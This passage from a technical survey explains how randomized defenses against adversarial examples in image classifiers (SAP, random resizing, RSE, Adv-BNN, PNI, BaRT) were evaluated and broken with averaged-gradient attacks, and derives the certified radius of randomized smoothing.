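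A linear classifier shows how high the variance is. If the image lies exactly on the decision boundary and all 3,072 inputs have equal weight, each coordinate of the true gradient is about $0.007/\sigma$, while the estimate from one draw has a standard deviation of about $0.7/\sigma$. Even reducing the error to the size of the coordinate itself takes around 10,000 draws. Backpropagation through a linear score gives the exact direction from a single draw.

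### A stand-in for steps without a gradient

Some defenses include a step with no useful gradient. Rounding each color value to one of 8 levels, for example, has a slope of zero except at the jumps between levels. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call such missing or incorrect gradients "shattered" and bypass them with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

BPDA runs the real defense when computing the network's output, but replaces the troublesome step with a differentiable stand-in when computing the gradient. If the defense applies a transformation $g$ that leaves the image looking much the same, so that $g(x)\approx x$, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose slope is 1:

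$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The attacker transforms the image, computes the gradient at the transformed image, and applies it to the original pixels. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. Using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes works much worse or fails completely, because the attack then optimizes against the stand-in instead of the actual defense.

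Image quilting and total variance minimization are random and hard to differentiate, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked them by combining BPDA with EOT. At each step, the attacker transforms the image several times with new randomness, computes a gradient at each result and averages the gradients. Breaking the combination that Guo and colleagues had recommended therefore required only two known techniques.

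BPDA's approximation of a transformation isn't always good enough. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) compared BPDA with an attack that used exact gradients wherever a transformation allowed them, and found BPDA far weaker. When a defense applies several transformations in a row, one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient. A defense may therefore survive BPDA only because the approximation was poor.

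### Fixed samples and the dropout detector

An attacker can keep the same random draws throughout the attack or replace them at every step. Fixed draws make this an ordinary optimization problem with a steady objective, but the perturbation may fit those draws and fail on others, as it did with the 21 patterns used against random resizing. Fresh draws avoid this but make the objective noisier. Replacing only some of the draws at each step also works. For their rendered objects, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues averaged across 40 poses per step and reused up to 32 of them from the step before, because rendering new poses was slow.

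*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* used fixed draws against the dropout detector, which flags an image when the network's predictions for it vary too much between runs. Carlini and Wagner first treated "detected" as an extra class and ran their usual attack, C&W, on the combined system. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. Since C&W has no distance limit, they took this as a failure of the optimization and looked for its cause.

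No single value of the constant $c$ could balance the detector's uncertainty measure $U$ against the rest of the attack's loss. The measure depends on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, while the rest of the loss uses logits, which vary much less.

They then dropped $U$ from the loss altogether. They sampled $K$ dropout networks, froze them, and added up the C&W losses for a target label $a$:

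$$\ell'(x')=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Big(\max_{i\ne a}Z_j(x')_i-Z_j(x')_a,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

If enough frozen networks give the target label, a newly drawn network will probably give it too. The predictions then agree, so $U$ is small even though the attacker never optimizes it. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The average L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where the changes were becoming noticeable. On CIFAR-10 it rose to 1.1, and the changes remained imperceptible.

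Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors they attacked that was "not completely broken", and called randomness the most promising direction for future work. The attack still succeeded but needed extra distortion, they argued, because fooling many dropout networks at once is about as hard as fooling a network the attacker can't see. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples that transferred between networks needed about four times the usual distortion.

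### Why hiding the draws is not enough

Keeping the draws secret is a legitimate part of a defense. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compare fresh randomness to an encryption key, which a defender may hide even when the method is public. What the secrecy can achieve is limited by the inequality

$$\max_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_r\big[\ell(x+\delta,r)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_\delta\ \ell(x+\delta,r)\Big],$$

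where $\ell(x+\delta,r)$ is 1 if draw $r$ gives the wrong label and 0 otherwise. On the right, the attacker sees the draw before choosing a perturbation. On the left, one perturbation has to work for as many draws as possible.

Suppose a defender tosses a coin to choose between two networks, and each can be fooled within the distance limit, but no single perturbation fools both. An attacker who sees the result of the toss can always succeed, while one who can't see it succeeds half the time. If a single perturbation does fool both networks, the attacker can always succeed without seeing the result.

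EOT attacks the left side directly. The expected classifier $\bar f$ is a fixed function, so it can have adversarial examples of its own. If the classifier mislabels $x+\delta$ on 70% of random draws, the attack succeeds 70% of the time, whether or not the attacker can predict the next draw. Randomness helps only if it makes $\bar f$ harder to attack.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) supports this view with experiments. It replaced several randomized defenses with deterministic versions that were no less robust, which suggests that unpredictability was not the source of the defenses' robustness.

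There is also a theoretical argument for randomization. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) cites a 2020 result that for every deterministic classifier there is a more robust random mixture of classifiers, which is possible because of cases like the coin toss. But a particular defense may not have found such a mixture. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) examined mixtures trained on the basis of this theory, which had looked much more robust than single networks under PGD. An attack better suited to mixtures showed that the gains were misleading.

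### Signs that a defense only masks its gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five results that should make a reader suspect masked gradients. All five can occur with random defenses, but two need careful interpretation when predictions vary between queries.

An iterative attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, because it can do everything the one-step attack does. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck in a local optimum or, as with random resizing, fitted its perturbation to too few random draws.

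A white-box attacker can use any attack available to someone without access to the defense, and so should do at least as well. Activation pruning failed this test because adversarial examples made for the undefended network did more damage than those made for the defense. For random defenses, the comparison should use examples transferred from an undefended network. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn that attacks that estimate gradients from queries do poorly on randomized models, so the failure of such attacks is weak evidence that a defense is robust.

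Accuracy should fall as the distance limit grows. If it doesn't, the attack is failing, but not necessarily because of a defense. FGSM did hardly any better against the undefended Inception-v3 network with a limit of 10 brightness levels than with a limit of 2.

An attack with no distance limit should succeed every time, since the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. But a defense that predicts from a single noise draw may occasionally give even that replacement the original label by chance. The test therefore makes more sense for the averaged prediction than for one draw.

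Random search should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the distance limit. But if a defense uses one noise draw per prediction and mislabels a clean image on 1% of draws, that search will produce about 1,000 errors even if none of the points is adversarial. Each misclassified point needs retesting on new draws to check whether the error was due to an unlucky draw.

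These five signs don't cover every case of masking, so a defense can show none of them and still be broken by a better attack. For random defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues also recommend freezing the randomness at a single value and attacking the resulting fixed network. If that attack fails too, the problem isn't the randomness, and drawing more samples won't fix it.

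## How randomized defenses fared once attacks averaged over the noise

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Three of them use randomness: stochastic activation pruning (SAP), random resizing and padding, and Guo and colleagues' image transformations. Accuracy fell to zero or close to it on all three, although breaking SAP took a second attack two years later, because the first had targeted a faulty copy of the defense. For comparison, PGD adversarial training, which makes predictions without randomness, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.031, or 8 brightness levels.

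The claims in this table come from robust-ml, a community list of published defenses:

| Defense | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| SAP, CIFAR-10 | 51% at L∞ 4/255 | 0% at L∞ 0.031 on the faulty copy, 0.1% on the correct version |
| Random resizing, ImageNet | 86% at L∞ 10/255 | 0% at L∞ 0.031 |
| Image transformations, ImageNet | 70% at normalized L2 0.06 | 0% at normalized L2 0.01 |

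The attacks in the case study ran for 100 to 10,000 steps, depending on how long they took to converge. On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test images, each with a random target label. Reaching a chosen label is harder than causing any error, but it is a more meaningful test on ImageNet because many of the classes are nearly alike.

### Random resizing and image transformations

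Xie and colleagues' strongest attack, optimized against 21 fixed patterns, reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues instead drew new patterns at every step, though they don't say how many. Their attack produced the target label every time and reduced accuracy to 0%.

They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image 10 times out of 10. An adversarial example that works on 90% of random draws would pass only 35% of the time, and one that works on 99% would pass 90% of the time. A 100% success rate means a single perturbation worked for nearly every way of resizing and padding the image.

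The 86% figure matches the score for resizing combined with ensemble adversarial training, while the 0% is for resizing alone. Athalye and colleagues note that the designers of both ImageNet defenses proposed adding adversarial training, but report no accuracy for either combination. They tested adversarial training with two defenses that don't depend on randomness, thermometer encoding and PixelDefend, and neither combination beat adversarial training alone. Ensemble adversarial training is also a weak defense, since Guo and colleagues had measured a network trained that way at 1.8% under DeepFool. Resizing with ensemble adversarial training probably wasn't robust, but the case study doesn't show this directly.

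The attack on each of Guo and colleagues' transformations depended on what made that transformation hard to differentiate. Averaging was enough for random crops, and BPDA alone was enough for bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, which aren't random. Attacking total variance minimization and quilting required both. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the original result, in which the best transformations kept over 60% accuracy, then cut accuracy to zero at the smallest perturbation size Guo and colleagues had considered.

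The size of that perturbation is slightly unclear. The results table lists an L2 size of 0.005, while the text gives a normalized size of 0.01 and a root-mean-square change of 0.05. The 0.05 is probably a misprint for 0.005, because a typical photograph has a root-mean-square pixel value of about 0.5, and a change of 0.005 would give the stated normalized size of 0.01. If so, the typical change is just over one brightness level.

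Guo and colleagues replied that their defense may be stronger when the attacker doesn't fully know the quilting process. That may be true, but it is a narrower claim than the one in their paper, where they expected randomness to help even against an attacker who knows the transformation. Keeping the process secret also differs from keeping the random draws secret, because a secret process gives no protection once it leaks.

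In slides for the conference talk, Carlini (2018) wrote that the group had shown its results to the defenses' designers. He also acknowledged that the attacks might contain mistakes, as one of them did, and pointed readers to the public code.

### The correction to the attack on activation pruning

Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP by averaging 10 gradients per step. They also had to fix a numerical problem, because SAP divides by survival probabilities that can be very close to zero. Accuracy fell to 9% at an L∞ limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

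Dhillon and Carlini later found that this attack had targeted an inaccurate copy of SAP. The real defense averages its output over several runs, but Carlini's copy used only one. To get the clean accuracy back to about 83% with a single run, he had doubled the number of draws that decide which activations survive. In a layer of 1,000 activations, this raises an average-sized activation's chance of surviving from 63% to 86%, so the copy was much less random than the real defense.

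The attack no longer worked on the correct version of SAP, which kept the accuracy its designers had claimed. Even after more than 10,000 steps, fewer than half of the targeted attacks succeeded at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Adversarial examples made for the undefended network produced the target label 70% of the time, which Dhillon and Carlini took as a sign that SAP was still masking its gradients.

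At each step, the corrected attack ran the image through stochastic activation pruning (SAP) as usual, but computed the gradient as if SAP had removed no activations. This cut accuracy to 0.1%.

The arithmetic of pruning suggests why this worked better than averaging. SAP scales each surviving activation by $1/q$, where $q$ is its survival probability, so the multiplier averages 1, with standard deviation

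$$\sqrt{\frac1q-1}.$$

For an activation a tenth of the average size, $q$ is about 0.095 and the multiplier's standard deviation is 3.1. Averaging 10 draws reduces it to about 1, as large as the multiplier's mean, and the errors build up over many layers. The plain network multiplies every activation by exactly 1, so its gradient has no sampling noise, although it isn't exactly the gradient of SAP's expected output, because the network is nonlinear and $q$ depends on the image.

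SAP was therefore broken, but not by averaging over 10 draws. The corrected result also uses a limit of 8 brightness levels, twice the limit in the 51% claim, and the erratum doesn't report accuracy at the smaller limit. Dhillon and Carlini write that the need for a different setting should have revealed the mistake, and that they could find it only because both groups had released their code.

### Random self-ensembles: weakened but not broken

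The case study didn't include random self-ensembles (RSE). Liu and colleagues had highlighted RSE's 86% accuracy under the C&W attack, but the attack had no fixed distance limit.

Liu and colleagues later tested Adv-BNN, their new method combining random weights with adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 using PGD with a fixed L∞ limit of 0.035. They reported 45.4% accuracy for Adv-BNN and around 31% for both RSE and PGD adversarial training. Their attack used one draw of the noise per step.

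*Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack* (2020) gave RSE higher scores on CIFAR-10, using another network:

| Attack | No defense | RSE |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.4% | 51.8% |
| PGD | 36.4% | 45.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.4% | 82.1% |
| C&W | 41.7% | 91.2% |

These results are weak evidence of RSE's worst-case accuracy, because PGD left the undefended network with 36.4% accuracy, whereas a strong PGD attack normally brings such a network close to zero. The differences between attacks are more informative. RSE raised accuracy by only 6 to 9 points under the two attacks with a fixed limit on perturbation size, but by about 50 points or more under DeepFool and C&W, which tend to stop near the decision boundary.

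These tests weakened RSE but did not break it completely. Its accuracy of about 31% at a perturbation size of 0.035 is still well above an undefended network's. That figure probably overstates RSE's robustness, because the attack used only one draw of the noise, and an attacker who averages more draws should do at least as well. Adv-BNN was tested with the same one-draw attack, and a later test showed how much difference averaging made.

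### Random weights and learned noise

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, used the authors' released networks for STL-10 and first reproduced their results. He then averaged the gradient over several draws of the weights at every step. He also tuned the adversarial training of the ordinary network, which made that baseline stronger. These are the accuracies at two L∞ limits:

| Network | Clean | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
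|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no randomness | 53.9% | 30.6% | n/a | 10.8% | n/a |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Adv-BNN lost its lead at the smaller limit and fell slightly behind at the larger one. Training on the stronger attack put it slightly ahead again, but Zimmermann doubted that the difference was significant. He tested only STL-10 because the published code for the other datasets had problems.

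Adding more steps would not have revealed the problem. Zimmermann used 150 steps and found that more didn't help, and Liu and colleagues had gone up to 1,000 with little change. An attack that samples the noise only once per step can appear to converge without reaching the best perturbation, however long it runs.

Liu and colleagues also found that random weights gave no robustness without adversarial training. Together with Zimmermann's result, this suggests that nearly all of Adv-BNN's robustness came from adversarial training.

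Other groups tried to learn how much noise to add. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) traces this work from RSE, whose designers set the noise level by hand, to methods that learn it along with the weights. The best documented case is *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018), or PNI, which changes each entry $v_i$ of a layer's weights or activations to

$$\tilde v_i = v_i+\alpha\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

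where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the layer's own entries and training sets the coefficient $\alpha$. Making a layer's values ten times larger makes the noise ten times larger too, so PNI avoids the problem RSE has with activations of no fixed scale. Like Adv-BNN, it also uses adversarial training.

PNI showed none of the five signs of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues had listed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, retested it on ImageNet photographs. They compared adversarially trained networks with and without PNI, using PGD with 10 steps and five restarts. The averaged attack used 25 draws per step on ResNet-50, which classified 100 ImageNet classes, and 5 on DeiT-S, which classified all 1,000. These are the results for noise on the weights with one coefficient per layer:

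| Network and L∞ limit | No noise, PGD | PNI, PGD | PNI, averaged PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

Popovic and colleagues tested PNI in 16 combinations of network, limit and type of noise. In all 16, PNI appeared to make the network more robust than the fixed one under ordinary PGD, but made it 1 to 8 points less robust under averaged PGD.

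PNI also raised accuracy on clean images in every case, in one from 78.1% to 82.5%. This may be because the noise weakened the attack used in training as well as the one used in testing. The network would then have trained on easier adversarial examples, which tends to leave it more accurate on clean images and less robust.

The attack exposed the weakness only when it combined averaging with repeated steps. Under averaged FGSM, which takes a single large step, all six DeiT-S variants with PNI still beat the network without noise. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the usual five checks, but warn that this may still miss some masked gradients.

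### A barrage of random transformations

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies a random selection of transformations to an image in a random order. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), these include JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming, color changes and denoising, each with random settings. Raff and colleagues reported that BaRT was 24 times as accurate under attack as adversarial training. They tested an attack that averaged over the randomness, but it relied on approximate gradients.

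Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner examined those approximations in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. The original code and weights weren't available, so they built their own version and trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Every attack averaged over random draws, took 40 steps and used an L∞ limit of 16 brightness levels. Only the source of the gradient differed:

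| Gradient used by the attack | All 26 transformations | 21 differentiable transformations |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Small networks trained to imitate the transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Each transformation treated as if it changed nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The networks that imitated the transformation, which the original evaluation had used, did worst. Treating the transformation as if it did nothing worked better. One reason is that each pixel of the networks' output depends only on input pixels up to 11 positions away, while cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel-wide image can move pixels much farther.

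Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest defense they could from random transformations. They dropped or replaced the non-differentiable ones, automatically tuned the strength of the rest, and averaged the output probabilities. They also improved the attack by averaging the network's raw scores instead of its losses, giving more weight to gradients that pass through its shortcut connections, and combining several momentum terms so that each step also uses information from earlier ones.

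| Attack | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Imagenette, L∞ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with averaging | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Standard EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Improved attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, averaging by itself left the defense looking strong. Momentum without the other two changes reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two without momentum reduced it to 51%, so the full attack needed all three. It also took more than a thousand steps for accuracy to level off. Sitawarin and colleagues explain the gains through gradient variance. For a smooth problem with a single peak, the error after $T$ steps is of order

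$$\frac1T+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt T},$$

where $\sigma$ here measures how much the gradient varies between draws. Once the second term dominates, halving the error takes four times as many steps, while halving $\sigma$ achieves the same thing without any extra steps.

AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, hardly affected the Imagenette defense. It usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, which makes sense for a fixed network. A random network may misclassify the image because of one unlucky draw, so the attack can stop before it finds a perturbation that works on most draws. AutoAttack's special mode for random defenses did even worse, leaving accuracy at 88.6%, almost the same as with no attack.

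On CIFAR-10, random transformations did provide some robustness, since the defense scored 29.9% and an ordinary network scored 0% at the same limit. Adding adversarial training raised the defense's score to 41.3%, but a PGD-trained network without any randomness scored 45.3%. On Imagenette, the combination scored 8.7% and PGD training scored 37.1%. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the combination's lower scores to the attack used during training, which produced weak adversarial examples because time allowed only 50 steps.

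*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) still describes BaRT as one of the few defenses to hold up against tailored attacks, citing 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is much better than the 0% of an undefended network, but well below what adversarial training achieves with a single run of the network per prediction.

### When a random choice can beat a fixed classifier

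None of these results proves that randomness is useless. Extending the earlier coin-toss example shows when a random choice between two networks beats both. Suppose that, within the distance limit, an attacker can

- fool both networks with the same perturbation on a share $c$ of images,
- fool either network on a share $s$, but only with different perturbations,
- fool only the first network on a share $a$, and only the second on a share $b$.

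Under attack, the first network has an error rate of $c+s+a$, and the second has $c+s+b$. If the defender tosses a fair coin for each prediction and the attacker can't see the result, the error rate is

$$c+\frac{s+a+b}{2}.$$

The coin toss beats both networks whenever $a$ and $b$ differ by less than $s$. With $c=0.2$, $s=0.4$ and $a=b=0.1$, each network has an error rate of 70%, and the coin toss has 50%. Cases like this underlie Pinot and colleagues' 2020 result that for every fixed classifier, some random mixture is more robust.

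The gain comes from $s$, the images on which the networks need different perturbations. Random resizing, noise layers and pruning all produce variations on a single set of weights, and the same perturbation tends to work on most of them. In the attack on random resizing, the 10-out-of-10 test showed that $c$ was close to 1, so unpredictability could add almost nothing. Training the networks to differ might increase $s$, but the gains claimed for such mixtures had proved misleading.

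Random preprocessing has a further problem. Let $x'$ be an image that fools the base classifier, and let $\eta(x')$ be the share of random transformations that change the label it gives. All the other transformations leave the wrong label in place, so

$$\Pr\big[\text{correct label on } x'\big]\le\eta(x').$$

A defender wants $\eta$ to be large on adversarial examples and small on clean images, where any change of label is usually a mistake. But adversarial examples look almost the same as clean images, so the more a network learns to ignore a transformation, the less that transformation can do to remove an attack. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao et al., 2022) describes this as a trade-off between robustness and invariance. At the extreme, a network that gives the same output under every transformation is just the base classifier, with the same adversarial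 examples.

Sitawarin and colleagues' two tuned defenses fit this pattern. On Imagenette, random transformations lowered clean accuracy by 6 points compared with an ordinary network, and accuracy under attack was 6%. On CIFAR-10, they lowered clean accuracy by 14 points, and accuracy under attack was 30%. The defense that changed the classifier more was also more robust, though two datasets with different limits are not enough to establish a rule.

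### Attackers who can try again

All the accuracies so far describe how often a prediction is right on average. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may need only one mistake. If each query gives a wrong label with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake in $n$ queries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a randomized defense misclassifies an image with probability $p=0.1$ on each query, it scores 90% on that image, but an attacker who submits the image 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A fixed classifier that gets the image right would get it right all 22 times. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas et al., 2023) covers this advantage and the difficulty of testing random defenses.

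The tuned Imagenette defense classified AutoAttack's adversarial examples with 85.5% accuracy on new random draws. Accuracy was 77.3% when Sitawarin and colleagues counted an image as an error if the defense misclassified it on any query during the attack. They say this second measure may be more realistic for some applications, but note that the best attack for it would be very different from EOT.

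Voting over many draws largely removes the problem. If 30% of draws are wrong, an attacker who queries a single-draw defense seven times has a 92% chance of getting at least one error. A vote over 51 draws is wrong only about once in 700 queries, which lowers that chance to about 1%. But voting also removes most of the unpredictability that the coin-toss argument relies on.

### Small noise against attackers who see only the outputs

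Noise is more useful against attacks that must estimate gradients from the classifier's scores, such as ZOO. Even noise too small to change the classifier's predictions can raise the number of queries these attacks need, though it doesn't prevent them.

Suppose a linear classifier has a weight vector of length 1 and gives an image a score of 0.5. Adding noise of 0.01 to each pixel value, about 2.6 brightness levels, changes the score by around 0.01, so the label almost never changes. An attacker picks a random direction, moves each pixel by about 0.001 one way and then the other, and compares the two scores. The move makes them differ by around 0.002, and the noise by around 0.014. The attacker has to average about 50 comparisons just to make the noise as small as the effect of the move.

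Whether the noise works depends on its size relative to the attacker's test step, not to the distance from the decision boundary. If the attacker moves each pixel by 0.01, the signal rises to 0.02, which is larger than the noise. A larger step makes the estimate of the local slope less accurate on a real network, though not on a linear classifier. The extra queries needed to average out the noise matter most if the defender charges for them or limits their number.

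Averaging the defender's output weakens this protection, as it does for RSE. A service that returns single noisy scores keeps the protection but gives less stable predictions.

An attacker can also avoid queries almost entirely by making adversarial examples on another network. Liu and colleagues measured how well this works by dividing the accuracy lost to transferred examples by the accuracy lost to examples made for the target itself. The ratio was about 0.85 in both directions between an ordinary network and one with random weights but no adversarial training, and about 0.5 to 0.6 among RSE, Adv-BNN and a PGD-trained network. Noise in the defender's scores can't prevent this transfer, because the attacker doesn't use those scores to build the examples.

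## How a vote over Gaussian noise yields a guarantee

A better attack could lower any of the accuracies under attack reported so far. For one kind of random defense, Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds whatever the attack. The defense adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote over the network's labels for them. If most noisy copies of an image get the same label, the vote also gives that label to every image within a certain L2 distance. They call the method randomized smoothing. Earlier proofs covered the same vote but guaranteed a smaller distance.

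### The smoothed classifier

Let $f$ be the base classifier and $x$ an image with $d$ pixel values. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give when Gaussian noise is added to $x$:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $c$ ranges over the possible labels, and $\varepsilon$ is a list of $d$ independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level. This method is similar to region-based classification, but uses Gaussian noise instead of points from a cube.

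Like the expected classifier, $g$ can only be estimated by sampling when $f$ is a deep network. The guarantee therefore combines a theorem about $g$ with a sampling procedure that checks the theorem's conditions with a small, known chance of error.

### The theorem

Let $A$ be the label that noisy copies of $x$ get most often, and let $p_A$ be the probability that a copy gets it. Let $p_B$ be the probability of the runner-up, $B$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses $\Phi$ and turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)=2.33$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g(x+\delta)=A$ for every perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2<R$, where

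$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

$R$ is the certified radius. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.05$, it comes to 0.37.

The theorem also holds if $p_A$ is replaced by any lower bound and $p_B$ by any upper bound. All the probabilities add up to 1, so $p_B$ is at most $1-p_A$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_A)=-\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, substituting this bound gives the simpler formula

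$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

In the example, the simple formula gives a radius of 0.32 instead of 0.37. The loss is larger when the remaining votes are spread over many labels. With $p_A=0.4$ and $p_B=0.2$, the full formula certifies a radius of 0.07, while the simple one certifies nothing because $p_A$ is below one half. Cohen and colleagues still use the simple formula because they found that votes against $A$ usually go to one other label.

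The theorem places no conditions on $f$, which can be a network of any size or design. The radius grows with both $\sigma$ and $p_A$, but in practice raising $\sigma$ tends to lower $p_A$, because more noise makes an image harder to recognize.

### Why the label can't change within the radius

The proof is simplest with two labels. The noisy copies of $x$ follow a Gaussian centered on $x$, and moving the image by $\delta$ shifts the center to $x+\delta$ without changing the Gaussian's shape. The base classifier stays the same, so the difference between the two Gaussians limits how much the vote can change.

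When $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the clouds overlap heavily. The probabilities they assign to any one region differ by at most

$$2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\Big)-1,$$

which is about 20% when $\delta$ is half as long as $\sigma$. This already gives a crude guarantee. If 90% of the noisy copies of $x$ get label $A$, at least 70% of the copies of $x+\delta$ must get it too. But a guarantee based on overlap alone never reaches beyond $1.35\sigma$, even if every copy of $x$ gets label $A$.

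A better bound comes from asking which base classifier would lose the most votes. Suppose an opponent can design $f$ freely, as long as it gives label $A$ to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$. The opponent wants as few copies of $x+\delta$ as possible to get label $A$. Giving that label to a point $z$ adds to both shares, in proportion to the density of each cloud at $z$. The opponent should therefore start with the points where this ratio of densities is lowest:

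$$\frac{\mu_{x+\delta}(z)}{\mu_x(z)}=\exp\Big(\frac{2\,\delta\cdot(z-x)-\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

and stop once the share at $x$ reaches $p_A$. These are the points that are likely around the clean image and unlikely around the perturbed one, as *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) puts it.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that no other choice does better. Call the opponent's region $S$, and let $t$ be the ratio at its edge. Any other region with at least the same share at $x$ leaves out some part $M$ of $S$ and includes some part $N$ outside it. In the cloud around $x$, $N$ must have at least as much probability as $M$ to make up for the loss. The ratio is at least $t$ throughout $N$ and at most $t$ throughout $M$, so

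$$\Pr_{x+\delta}[N]\ \ge\ t\,\Pr_x[N]\ \ge\ t\,\Pr_x[M]\ \ge\ \Pr_{x+\delta}[M].$$

Replacing $M$ with $N$ therefore can't reduce the share of label $A$ at $x+\delta$, and $S$ is the worst case.

The ratio depends on $z$ only through $\delta\cdot(z-x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the perturbation. The worst-case region is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. A linear classifier's vote falls furthest among all classifiers, including deep networks, that fit the vote at $x$.

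The rest is a calculation in one dimension. Along the direction of $\delta$, the noise is an ordinary Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. For label $A$ to win a share $p_A$ at $x$, the boundary has to lie $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ standard deviations away. Moving the image toward it by $\|\delta\|_2$ uses up $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ of these, so for any base classifier

$$\Pr\big[f(x+\delta+\varepsilon)=A\big]\ \ge\ \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

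Label $A$'s guaranteed share of the vote stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.9$, label $A$ keeps at least 68% of the vote under a perturbation of length 0.2, and its share cannot fall to 50% unless the length reaches 0.32.

With more than two labels, the same argument limits how much a rival can gain. The runner-up's share at $x+\delta$ is at most $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$, and so is the share of every other rival. Label $A$ stays ahead while

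$$\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\ >\ \Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma},$$

which rearranges to the full formula for $R$.

Salman and colleagues give a shorter proof based on slopes. They show that $\Phi^{-1}\big(\Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=A]\big)$ can't change by more than $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, whatever $f$ is. In the example, it starts at 1.28 and falls by at most 4 per unit, so the input must move at least 0.32 before it reaches zero, where the vote is tied. Unlike the slope argument for random self-ensembles, this proof doesn't need a convex loss or small noise, because it applies to the averaged vote instead of the network itself. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) uses the same bound for a score based on a network's internal features.

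### How tight the radius is

As *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes, $R$ is the largest radius that can be certified from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. For any perturbation $\delta$ longer than $R$, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that has these probabilities at $x$ but whose vote changes at $x+\delta$. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about $f$.

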